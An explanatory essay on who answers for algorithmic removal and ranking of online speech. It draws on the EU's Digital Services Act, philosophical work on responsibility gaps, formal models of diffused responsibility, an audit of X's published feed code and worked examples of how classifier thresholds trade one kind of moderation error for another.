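# The accountability gap in automated control of public speech: who answers for what algorithms remove, rank and recommend

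## What does it mean to answer for an automated decision about speech?

Social media companies use software to decide which posts stay online, which are removed and which reach a large audience. They make more of these decisions than any human staff could handle. Platforms in the European Union must file a short explanation when they restrict a user's content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects these filings, and it held 3.8 billion of them from 367 platforms for the six months to September 2026. Software alone made 43% of the decisions. Unsafe or prohibited products were the second most common reason for a restriction, but many of the decisions concerned things people wrote, filmed or shared.

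When an automated decision about speech goes wrong, the person it harms may find that nobody has to explain it, correct it or compensate them. Researchers and campaigners call this an accountability gap.

Content moderation means deciding whether a user's post stays up, comes down, carries a label or reaches fewer people. A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, defines both terms similarly. In the adopted text from the Council of the EU, moderation includes "demotion", more often known as downranking. The platform leaves a demoted post online but shows it to fewer people. Moderation in this legal sense aims mainly at content that is illegal or breaks the platform's own terms. But a post can also reach fewer people because the recommender system predicts that few will care about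 it, and its author usually cannot tell which of the two happened.

Amplification, the reverse of downranking, occurs when a platform's ranking shows a post to more people than would have seen it without that ranking. The DSA's list of definitions doesn't include it. Amplification is hard to define because it compares the real feed with a hypothetical one, which somebody has to choose. A common choice is a list of posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

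### From upload to appeal

A post passes through up to seven steps: upload, automated check, sometimes human review, selection, ranking, display and, if someone objects, appeal. Posts often return to the automated check because any reader can report them.

The author uploads the post under rules that the platform's policy staff wrote. National law plays a small part. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

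The automated check comes next, often before anyone else has seen the post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, divides the work. One group of engineers builds general models that recognise what is in a photo or process text. Other teams build on these to make narrower models that each predict something specific, such as whether a post is hate speech. (Engineers call a model that sorts items into categories a classifier.) Separate software then acts on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to a human reviewer.

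An automated system removes a post when a model's prediction passes a threshold that people at the company chose. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, imagines a platform that bans images of nipples except in breastfeeding. It might automatically block an image when the model is more than 95% confident that it shows a nipple and more than 80% confident that it doesn't show a baby. Changing either number would change which images are blocked. Some of the technology also comes from outside vendors. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, notes that AI systems often use other parties' datasets and software, and that the people relying on them may not know where they came from or how good they are.

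If the software passes the post on, a reviewer looks at it. Many reviewers work for contractors, which at Meta have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June 2026, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company wanted to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). In Meta's own tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. But *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the *Guardian* the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often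 take down posts they shouldn't. Both accounts could be true, since an average can improve while results in one language get worse.

For each user, the recommender system then selects a pool of candidates from the posts that were not removed, ranks them by a prediction of what that user will watch, like or share, and displays the top ones with advertisements in between. Engineers choose what the system predicts and how much each prediction counts toward the ranking.

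Appeals are mainly available to people who write posts. In the EU, a service that removes or restricts a post must tell its author why and cite the law or term of service involved, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. The author can then complain to the platform, and after that to an independent dispute body or a court. It is less clear whether a person at the company reviews the complaint. In March, Meta told users in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only through AI.

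Several parties influence what happens to a post without handling it themselves. Advertisers pay for the feed and can withdraw their money. In August 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued a research group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, claiming that the group had cost it tens of millions of dollars by driving away leading advertisers. The suit failed in March 2024, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Regulators and courts can order a platform to change what it does. The audience reads, reports and shares posts, and its clicks influence later ranking. The last party is the person a post is about, who may not have an account on the platform.

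### The four parts of accountability

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum is a person or body that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A claim that someone is accountable therefore needs to specify who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequence.

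Brazil's 2026 presidential election provides an example of all four. According to Wallace, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the Superior Electoral Court in October that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of the campaign's posts. It also complained that Meta's automatic translation had changed a comment calling Lula's opponent a future prisoner into one calling him the future president. The court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. It then found Meta's first reply insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove its case. Meta blamed technical errors, denied any unequal treatment and listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Prosecutors objected that Meta still had not explained how its AI tool treated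 content about each candidate.

By early November the court had not decided whether to fine anyone. Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't depend on a fine, because for him the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information.

In the United States that same month, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. A Meta vice president first blamed an abnormal volume of posts, shares or comments. By the following day, he was saying that Meta's security systems had picked up an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts. The public got two explanations, but no forum had demanded either, and nobody with power over Meta was in a position to reject the first. Bovens would not count this as accountability, because Meta was free to say whatever it liked and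 was not addressing anyone in particular.

Most of the disagreement is over whom the decision-maker must answer to. Lechterman cites a finding by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The same could be said of platforms. Feerst observes that a platform company ultimately answers to its shareholders, who want low risk and high profit and may care very little about a wrongly removed post. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds a third party to Bovens's pair: the public that lives with the system and often has to go through the courts to be heard. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) makes the stronger claim that anyone harmed by blameworthy action almost always has standing to demand an explanation.

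It is also hard to say what a platform is answering for, which could be a single removed post, the threshold that led to its removal, or the rule behind that threshold. Feerst warns against mistaking disagreement for inaccuracy. Engineers can measure how often a model confuses a dog with a muffin because people agree on which is which, but well-meaning civic groups define hate speech differently. A platform that reports a low error rate has answered for how well it applied its own definition, but not for the definition itself.

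### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Accountability travels with three other ideas that people often use as synonyms. Each can occur with none of the others.

A person or organisation is morally responsible for an outcome when others can fairly blame them for it or expect them to put it right. An engineer who knows that a new filter wrongly classifies one dialect as abusive, and releases it anyway, is responsible for the resulting errors even if the company keeps no records, the country has no law on the matter, and nobody ever asks the engineer to explain the decision.

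Accountability can also exist without responsibility. This is routine in government, where ministers answer for what their officials did. Suppose a platform's new chief executive testifies behind closed doors to a parliamentary committee about a predecessor's mistake, and loses the job because the committee is angry. The executive did nothing wrong, owes nobody damages and disclosed nothing to the public. Some philosophers would dispute this example because they hold that people can be accountable only for what they are responsible for. Lechterman contrasts their position with that of Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, who holds that people can owe an account of what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did. Her usage fits how institutions work, and it is more useful when people have to answer for what software does.

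Liability is a legal duty to pay, stop or repair, which a court or regulator imposes. Under a strict-liability rule, a company must pay for a harm even if it was not at fault, and it could settle the claim confidentially without explaining anything. Legislatures can also remove liability. In the United States, Section 230, enacted in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post. The EU's hosting exemption, now in the DSA, protects a service that stores users' content if it does not know the content is illegal, or if it removes the content quickly after finding out. The exemption does not apply when the user acts under the service's authority or control.

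Transparency means that outsiders can see what an organisation does. Lechterman reports that Reddit once released code showing how its moderation algorithm worked, and prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. Even if they had agreed, Reddit would have had no obligation to reply to them. As Bovens argues, openness gives a forum information to work with, but accountability also requires someone to act as that forum.

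### Three complaints under one name

Lechterman defines an accountability gap as a systematic failure of either agreement on who owes an account to whom and by what standard, or the ability to give that account. Everyday use is looser. An early news item, Axios' *AI's accountability gap*, grouped together complaints that people can't tell when AI is shaping their social feed, that they have little say, and that companies that slip up suffer little more than "a short-lived PR fuss". People use the phrase for at least three distinct situations.

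One argument is that nobody can fairly be blamed, because no one intended or foresaw what the software did and each of the many people involved contributed too little to seem at fault. Philosophers have a stronger version, called the responsibility gap, in which no human meets the conditions for being responsible for some of what learning machines do.

Another problem is that nobody can compel an explanation. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms out of court. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to hand over the content that an independent reviewer would need to see. Someone may well be to blame in these cases, but the reviewer can't find out.

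The third is that nobody offers a remedy. *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Public Sphere*, by Cowls, Darius and colleagues, calls this an accountability gap, in which users have no effective way to challenge a violation. It separates this from an information gap, in which regulators cannot see what moderation does to free expression. A platform that restores a post without explaining the removal closes the remedy gap but leaves the explanation gap open.

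Two invented cases show how differently the three complaints can fall.

**Case A.** A woman posts a truthful account, with video, of how police officers treated a man during an arrest. A classifier wrongly flags the post as violating the platform's rules on violent content, and the platform removes it within seconds, without any employee looking at it.

**Case B.** A user falsely accuses a local doctor of harming patients. The recommender system predicts that the accusation will hold attention and shows it to two million people.

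In Case A it is hard to find a culprit, but it is clear whom to notify, and in the EU the platform must give her its reasons. A successful appeal would restore the post, possibly after the public has lost interest in the arrest. In Case B the user who wrote the lie is to blame for it. It is a separate question who, if anyone, is to blame for its reaching two million readers, because the author alone might have reached a few hundred. The platform has no restriction to explain, since it restricted nothing, and the doctor was not a party to any of it. The doctor can report the post, but even if it is removed, two million people have already read it.

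A platform that lowers its thresholds to catch more accusations like the one in Case B should also expect to remove more videos like the one in Case A. Meta concedes that technology that is too aggressive will remove millions of posts that break no rule.

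## Is there really an accountability gap?

Suppose nobody at the platform wanted to remove the arrest video in Case A, and nobody could have predicted that the classifier would flag it. Some philosophers would conclude that nobody is responsible for the removal. If they are right, a better appeals system could restore the video, but no inquiry would find a person to blame.

### The argument from control and knowledge

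The argument dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over what led to it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control or knowledge of what a learning machine will do in a particular case.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
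4. So nobody is responsible for some of what learning machines do.

Matthias calls people responsible if they should be able to explain themselves when asked, or if others may fairly resent, blame or praise them. He illustrates the first premise with ordinary machines. Operators learn from the manual what a device will do, and control passes to them with that knowledge. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

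The second premise comes from the way engineers build learning systems. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and fix every error, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, so people have to infer its behaviour by testing it. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use, so they cannot improve without making mistakes. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

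Matthias doesn't argue for the third premise. The philosopher Trystan Goetze does, briefly, in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA. Goetze argues that no existing computer system has the kind of control and knowledge a moral agent needs, whatever kind that is.

The second premise fits recommender systems better than classifiers. A recommender adapts to what users click on, much as the lift adapts to its passengers. A company can test a classifier before releasing it, and people choose the threshold at which it acts.

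One of Matthias's own examples also counts against him. A program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, and its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, though it raises more false alarms as a result. Matthias thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm, because the programmer chose the less dangerous kind of error. He may be right, but the reason would be that the programmer chose well, not that the programmer had no control. A platform also chooses between removing too much and removing too little, and it may choose badly.

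Matthias anticipates part of this objection. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, errors are still possible, so we cannot use statistics to determine who is responsible. This is reasonable for a single delayed lift. But a person who adopts a policy knowing that it will wrong roughly a thousand people a day is responsible for adopting it, even without knowing who they will be.

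He also argues that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. His argument is plausible for checking billions of uploads but less so for ranking, since a platform could list the newest posts first.

### Why people may fail to answer even when someone is at fault

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum had raised a different worry, that computers would make it harder to see who was at fault and that people would stop coming forward to answer for harm, sometimes because they were honestly puzzled and sometimes to avoid blame. She described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* applies them to machine learning and works out what each one hides.

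The problem of many hands hides who caused the harm, because so many people contributed to it. Calling an error a "bug" hides possible carelessness, because developers tend to treat bugs as unavoidable. Blaming the computer treats a machine as a moral agent and hides the people who could answer. Nissenbaum called the last barrier ownership without liability, meaning that companies own the software but use their terms of service to disclaim liability for what it does. Here the company doesn't have to answer even if everyone knows who is at fault.

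All of these barriers can arise even when someone could have predicted what the machine would do. Meta gave the "bug" explanation when it told Brazil's electoral court that technical errors had restricted the Lula campaign's posts. The explanation may have been true, but it did not settle whether Meta had been careless.

The 2022 article also uses Bovens's idea of a forum that can demand answers. With such a forum, an institution can decide in advance who must answer, whether or not that person is to blame. It might pick whoever has the most money, understands the system best or holds the most senior post.

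Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four kinds, which Da Silva (2024) summarises in *Responsibility Gaps*. In a culpability gap, there is nobody to blame. In a moral accountability gap, people become less able to reflect on their own behaviour or explain that of others, as when a reviewer who follows a model's suggestions can no longer say why a post came down. In a public accountability gap, people cannot obtain the reasons for a decision. In an active responsibility gap, people don't understand how their own actions relate to what the technology does, as when an engineer improves a prediction of watch time without knowing which posts will spread as a result.

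Da Silva objects to putting all four under one name, because they have different causes and need different solutions. Software that explained its decisions might give the woman in Case A her reasons and still leave nobody to blame. He reserves the term "responsibility gap" for cases where people strongly sense that someone should bear more responsibility than the leading theories can assign to anyone. A storm that destroys a house leaves no such gap, since nobody can reasonably expect a person to answer for it.

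### Three ways of denying the gap

Da Silva discusses a case that involved no learning machine, the 1987 sinking of a ferry in the English Channel, in which nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault for a punishment that seemed to match the disaster.

Joan Llorca Albareda, a philosopher at the University of Granada, argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that the gap learning machines seem to create comes down to older problems of responsibility. If only individuals can be responsible, it is the problem of many hands. If groups can be responsible too, the question is whether the group is to blame. Which problem remains depends on what kind of agency one thinks an AI system has.

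Treating the platform company as the responsible party is attractive because the company has goals, makes rules and can change both, and people outside it already criticise it as a single body. Philosophers who think that only human beings can deserve blame will reject this, and they still face the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. Da Silva adds that many hands and responsibility gaps do not always coincide, because even a committee of three can produce a gap.

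In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener rejects the first premise and concludes that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. In his account, people must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. A driver who told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him would treat them with contempt. He owes them an answer, even if all he can truthfully say is that he did his best and failed.

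Kiener thinks the same is true when several people contribute. He imagines a self-driving car that crashes after its software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner had fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Kiener thinks the engineer and the owner must each answer for all of it. He follows another philosopher, Michael Zimmerman, in denying that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. By this reasoning, the engineers who trained the classifier in Case A, the staff who wrote the rule and the managers who set the threshold would all owe the woman an answer.

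The doctor in Case B may want more than an explanation. Matthias counted people as responsible if they either owed an explanation or deserved blame, and Kiener's argument supports only the first kind of responsibility. It also depends on a prior duty. Drivers clearly have a duty not to hit people, but it is less clear that a platform has a duty to protect the doctor from someone else's lie.

The philosopher Peter Königs questions whether a gap would matter. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) places him among those who hold that existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty. Matthias himself gives an example. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance for many other accidents. Similarly, a platform could restore a post and compensate its author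 without finding anyone at fault.

This works well for losses that money or a restored post can repair. But Da Silva notes that people who worry about gaps also care about reasons and apologies, and a payment from an insurance fund doesn't include an apology from whoever made the decision. Königs's position also depends on institutions to absorb the losses, and the doctor in Case B may not find one that can help.

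### A chain of three approvals

Much of this dispute depends on what "responsible" means. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study people who make one choice each, in a fixed order, knowing what those before them chose. Under their definition, a person is responsible for a bad outcome if that person had a choice that would have prevented it, whatever anyone did afterwards.

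In symbols, person *i* is responsible when

¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

is true. Here γ means that the bad outcome does not happen, and vᵢ is person *i*'s choice. The first part of the formula says that the bad outcome did happen. The rest says that *i* had some choice (∃) that would have kept γ true for every choice (∀) by the people who came later. The choices of the people before *i* stay as they were.

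At a hypothetical company, an engineer, a policy manager and an executive vote in that order on whether to release a faulty speech filter. The company releases it if at least two of them approve.

| Engineer | Manager | Executive | Responsible for the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | approves or rejects | nobody |
| approves | rejects | approves | executive |
| rejects | approves | approves | manager and executive |

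In the top row, the engineer could have rejected the filter, but the other two might still have approved it. The manager could have rejected it, but the executive might have supplied the second approval. By the time the executive voted, the filter already had two approvals. Nobody could have guaranteed that the company would not release it, so nobody is responsible, even if all three voted for it.

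In the bottom row, the engineer has rejected the filter. The manager could have stopped it, because a second rejection would have left it with at most one approval. The executive could have stopped it in the same way, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that it can lead to a "circle of blame", in which each person blames the others.

The company can change these results by changing its voting rule. If all three must approve, each has a veto, and all three are responsible whenever the filter goes out. If one approval is enough and the engineer gives it, nobody is responsible, because the engineer could not have stopped the other two from approving and their votes came too late to matter. Jiang and Naumov give a real example with this structure. In many US states, a death row prisoner receives clemency only if a board and the governor both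 support it. If the board refuses, it can say that the governor might have refused anyway, and the governor can say that the board had already decided.

With three people, a table is enough to find the gaps, but the general problem is much harder. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking whether a decision procedure is free of gaps is Π₃-complete, and computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists for problems in this class. A large company could not easily check every possible combination of choices in its approval process.

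The definition is stricter than ordinary judgement because it depends on control but not knowledge, so the executive in the middle row is responsible even if nobody mentioned the fault. It is also more lenient, because the manager in the top row is not responsible under it, even though the manager's vote made the release certain. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival definition, under which people are responsible when their own action guaranteed the outcome. Under that definition, the manager is responsible and the gap disappears.

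The table also leaves out whoever set up the vote. Suppose a director could have cancelled the filter before the engineer saw it. Cancelling would have prevented the release whatever the others did, so the director is responsible in every row. The gap in the top row exists only if the analysis starts after the company decides to build the filter.

### An impossibility theorem and its axioms

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim a more general result. They consider groups of people and AI systems that act together, and propose four axioms for dividing responsibility among the members:

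- **Attributability:** only members who had a causal effect on an outcome can have a share of the responsibility.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee that type of outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member must have a share that isn't trivially small.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop, in which people and AI systems keep responding to one another. It also depends on how autonomous the AI systems are, which Tibebu and Shemtaga measure by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often a system acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. They argue that if Λ is the lowest such product in the loop, no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability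 above 1 − Λ.

If the loop has *k* members, their shares add up to at most *k*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*k*. In a loop of three with Λ = 0.7, each member's share is at most 0.3 and the total is at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits or more transparency would not help unless they also made the AI systems less autonomous.

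The theorem can apply to a feed because the recommender chooses posts, the user reacts, and the recommender adjusts. This loop has two members, so the impossibility would begin at Λ = 0.5. The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that checks an upload once and isn't adjusted in response to what follows, because there is no loop. Nobody yet knows whether a commercial recommender falls above or below 0.5. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which shows that the model is internally consistent, but they leave measuring real systems to later work.

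The axioms would still apply to a platform company even if its recommender were highly autonomous. The proof relies on outcomes that only members of the loop can affect, on the grounds that an outsider's action does not change the rules by which the members behave. But an outsider can change the information that those rules work on, and some platform staff do this as part of their job. Staff who tell the recommender to predict comments instead of watch time are not in the loop with any user, but their decision affects every feed. Under the attributability axiom, they can therefore have a share, which could include the tenth that seemed to belong to nobody.

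The foreseeability bound also depends on how broadly one describes the outcome. Nobody at the company could have foreseen that this doctor would face this accusation, but they could easily have foreseen that a system which rewards attention would spread some false accusations. The axiom refers to types of outcome, so it allows the broader description.

Completeness depends on the idea that responsibility is divided like a pie, which Kiener rejects. If two people can each be fully responsible for one crash, their shares need not add up to 1. As Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge, courts sometimes take a similar approach by holding each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm.

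A company that counts as one agent easily satisfies non-vacuity, because it can have a large share by itself. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Letting members pool their foresight only raises the level of autonomy at which the problem begins. The theorem is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to divide the blame for a recommendation exactly among engineers, users and software, but much less of one for a regulator that wants to fine the company.

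### Which gap is left?

The claim that nobody is to blame is the weakest of the three complaints about automated decisions. It may be true of individual employees who each did a small job carefully, or of a single error that nobody could have foreseen. It is hard to believe of the company as a whole, which decided what to predict, where to set the threshold and how many mistakes to accept. Whether the company deserves blame for a particular harm depends on what it knew and what else it could have done, as it would for any other company.

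The other two complaints, that nobody can compel an explanation and that nobody offers a remedy, still hold despite all of these objections. If Kiener is right, many people owe the woman in Case A an explanation, but that doesn't give her the power to make them provide one. Königs may be right that institutions can deal with harm without finding a culprit, but someone has to create those institutions and pay for them. A company may choose its goals and thresholds, know roughly how many people its errors will hurt, and deserve blame for the result, while the people it hurts have no way to hold it accountable.

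Matthias now attributes some of the problem to power. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, along with rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

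## Why is it hard to trace a removed or promoted post to a human decision?

People at a platform decide what its software predicts and how certain a prediction must be before the software acts on it. Tracing a single post back to those decisions is hard because dozens of programs may have handled the post, using settings that different teams chose, and platforms rarely publish the programs or the settings.

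X is a partial exception, because it has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, audited the September 2025 release to find out how much an outsider could learn from it. Because the release has about 615,000 lines, they started from the finished feed on a user's screen and traced each decision back through the code to whatever produced it. They recorded a dead end whenever this led to something X had not published.

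They also checked that the feed still used each piece of code. X had left code from 2023 in the release, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who skipped this check could have accused X of practices the published feed no longer used.

Bekavac and Mayer sorted the parts they found into four classes:

- **Class I, fully inspectable:** X has published both the code and the numbers it uses.
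- **Class II, parameter-dependent:** the code is public, but X sets the numbers somewhere else.
- **Class III, interface only:** the code asks another system for an answer, and outsiders cannot see how that system works.
- **Class IV, opaque:** outsiders can see only a name.

### One reply on its way to a stranger

The audit traces a reply by a user who pays for X's blue checkmark. The person who might see it does not follow the author.

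When that person opens the feed, X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the person follows and from strangers. About 35 sources supply the strangers' posts, and the reply comes from one of them. X discards the reply if it is more than 48 hours old or the person has already seen it. Other services then add information to it, such as the author's checkmark and how well the post matches the reader's interests. They may also add labels from Grok, X's large language model.

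A ranking model called Navi predicts how likely the reader is to react in each of 15 ways, including liking, replying and reposting. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. It then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the post comes from a stranger, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the original score. Four filters can still remove the post if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. X mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

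| Stage | What outsiders can see | What they cannot see | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | the list of sources | which sources X uses, and how many posts each supplies | II, III |
| First filters | the 48-hour limit and the check for posts already seen | nothing | I |
| Attaching information | what kinds of information X attaches | the services that supply it | III |
| Ranking | the formula and the default multipliers | the model, the weights and any changes to the multipliers | II, III |
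| Grok filters | the rule that removes a labelled post | how Grok chooses the label, and whether the filters are on | II, III |
| Mixing | where advertisements and suggestions go | the code behind a video carousel | I, IV |

Outsiders can inspect X's 48-hour limit completely, but not the model that scores every post. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, and the parts that matter most for filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect. X had withheld its ranking models, Grok's instructions, the settings that turn whole systems on or off, and the criteria for a list of "evergreen" posts, which can reach readers by extra routes.

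X's use of Grok has made decisions about posts harder to trace. X's 2023 release included the training code for an abuse classifier and the names of its eight labels. X did not release the trained model, but a researcher who obtained it could have studied which posts it would label as abuse. In the 2025 code, a filter just receives Grok's label that a post is spam, and the release doesn't define "spam", "slop" or "low quality". Even Grok's instructions would not be enough to establish why it labelled a particular post, because a language model may give a different answer the second time. X stores the first answer, so an auditor would need the stored labels too.

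Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* describes a similar change in ranking. Anyone who reads the code can find a preference that programmers wrote into it. X's newer ranking model learns from likes, replies and reposts, so it can favour inflammatory posts without anyone writing a rule that tells it to. People at X still chose to train it on those reactions, but the users who reacted also shaped the result.

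### Two posts and four weights

In the public code of September 2025, X had set all 30 ranking weights to 0.0. With those values every post would get the same score, so X must have been using others. The weights X published in 2023 give an idea of what the values in use might look like. Under them, a likely reply counted 27 times as much as a likely like. PostEverywhere reproduces the list, and four of its weights are enough to rank two invented posts.

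One post is the false accusation from Case B against a doctor. The other is health advice from the same doctor. The percentages are the model's estimates of how one reader will react.

| Reaction | Weight in 2023 | Doctor's advice | False accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 8% |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.255** | **0.756** |

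The accusation scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.08 − 369 × 0.001 = 0.756. That is about three times the advice's score, although the reader is four times as likely to like the advice. Nearly all of the accusation's score comes from the chance that the reader will argue with it.

If the weight for replies were below about 6.3, the doctor's advice would rank first. Somebody at the company chose 13.5, so the accusation does. An outsider who sees only zeros can't tell whether X rewards arguments, how heavily it penalises posts that people are likely to report, or whether a different choice would have kept the accusation out of the feed.

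X filled in some of these gaps on 13 August 2026, when it published working weights and more of its filtering code, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Bekavac and Mayer's audit does not cover this newer code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August release, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. With these weights, the accusation still scores higher than the advice, but its lead shrinks from 0.50 to 0.04. Reposts don't affect the lead because both posts are equally likely to be reposted. The real system now makes about sixty predictions for each post, so four weights can't reproduce an actual ranking.

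The weights X uses to rank posts also keep changing. Mick, who has followed X's releases, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for a reader marking a post "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. To explain why a post spread in October, an investigator would need the weights X was using then.

### An error rate is a choice

Removals also depend on numbers that people choose. Suppose users upload one billion posts, and 0.1% of them, or one million, break a rule. If a classifier removes 95% of the posts that break the rule and 1% of the rest, it correctly removes 950,000 posts and wrongly removes 9.99 million, or more than ten for every correct removal.

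The company could truthfully say that its classifier classified 99% of all posts correctly, but one that removed nothing would be correct for 99.9% of them. We therefore learn very little from overall accuracy when few posts break the rule. Someone whose post was removed would learn more from the share of removals that were correct, which here is under 9%.

The company can reduce the number of wrong removals by raising the threshold, but the software will then also miss more posts that do break the rule. Suppose that a higher threshold means that the same classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest:

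| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 950,000 | 800,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts left online | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Other posts removed by mistake | 9,990,000 | 499,500 |

The higher threshold removes about 63 fewer innocent posts for each additional rule-breaking post it leaves online. That trade-off may be good for a rule against mild insults and terrible for one against death threats. Engineers can measure it, but they can't determine from the measurements which errors matter more. Somebody has to make that judgement, even if they do it by accepting the software's default setting. A better classifier would reduce both kinds of error, but the company would still have to choose a threshold.

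X's August code contains a choice of this kind. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X applies 26 more checks to a post when the reader doesn't follow its author. Some of these checks use classifiers that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. This is sensible because people who follow an account have asked to see its posts. But X can then hide a post from non-followers while showing it to followers, and the author may notice only that fewer people are replying.

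X now lets users who post at least ten times a month download a file showing whether it has labelled their account or posts, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The woman in Case A would learn from such a file that a label existed, but to challenge it she would also need to know what had triggered it.

Meta provides the best-documented example of a threshold. According to internal documents reviewed by Reuters (articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*), Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. Likely scammers below that level could keep advertising, but Meta charged them more in its ad auctions. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the higher charges were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in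 tests they reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue.

Meta's rule required its software to be 95% sure that an advertiser was a fraudster before the advertiser was removed. In the example of a billion posts, 95% was instead the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier caught. A system with a rule like Meta's could still miss most of the fraud. Suppose its estimates are accurate and it gives 1,000 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudsters. About 900 of them are, and all 1,000 stay on the platform.

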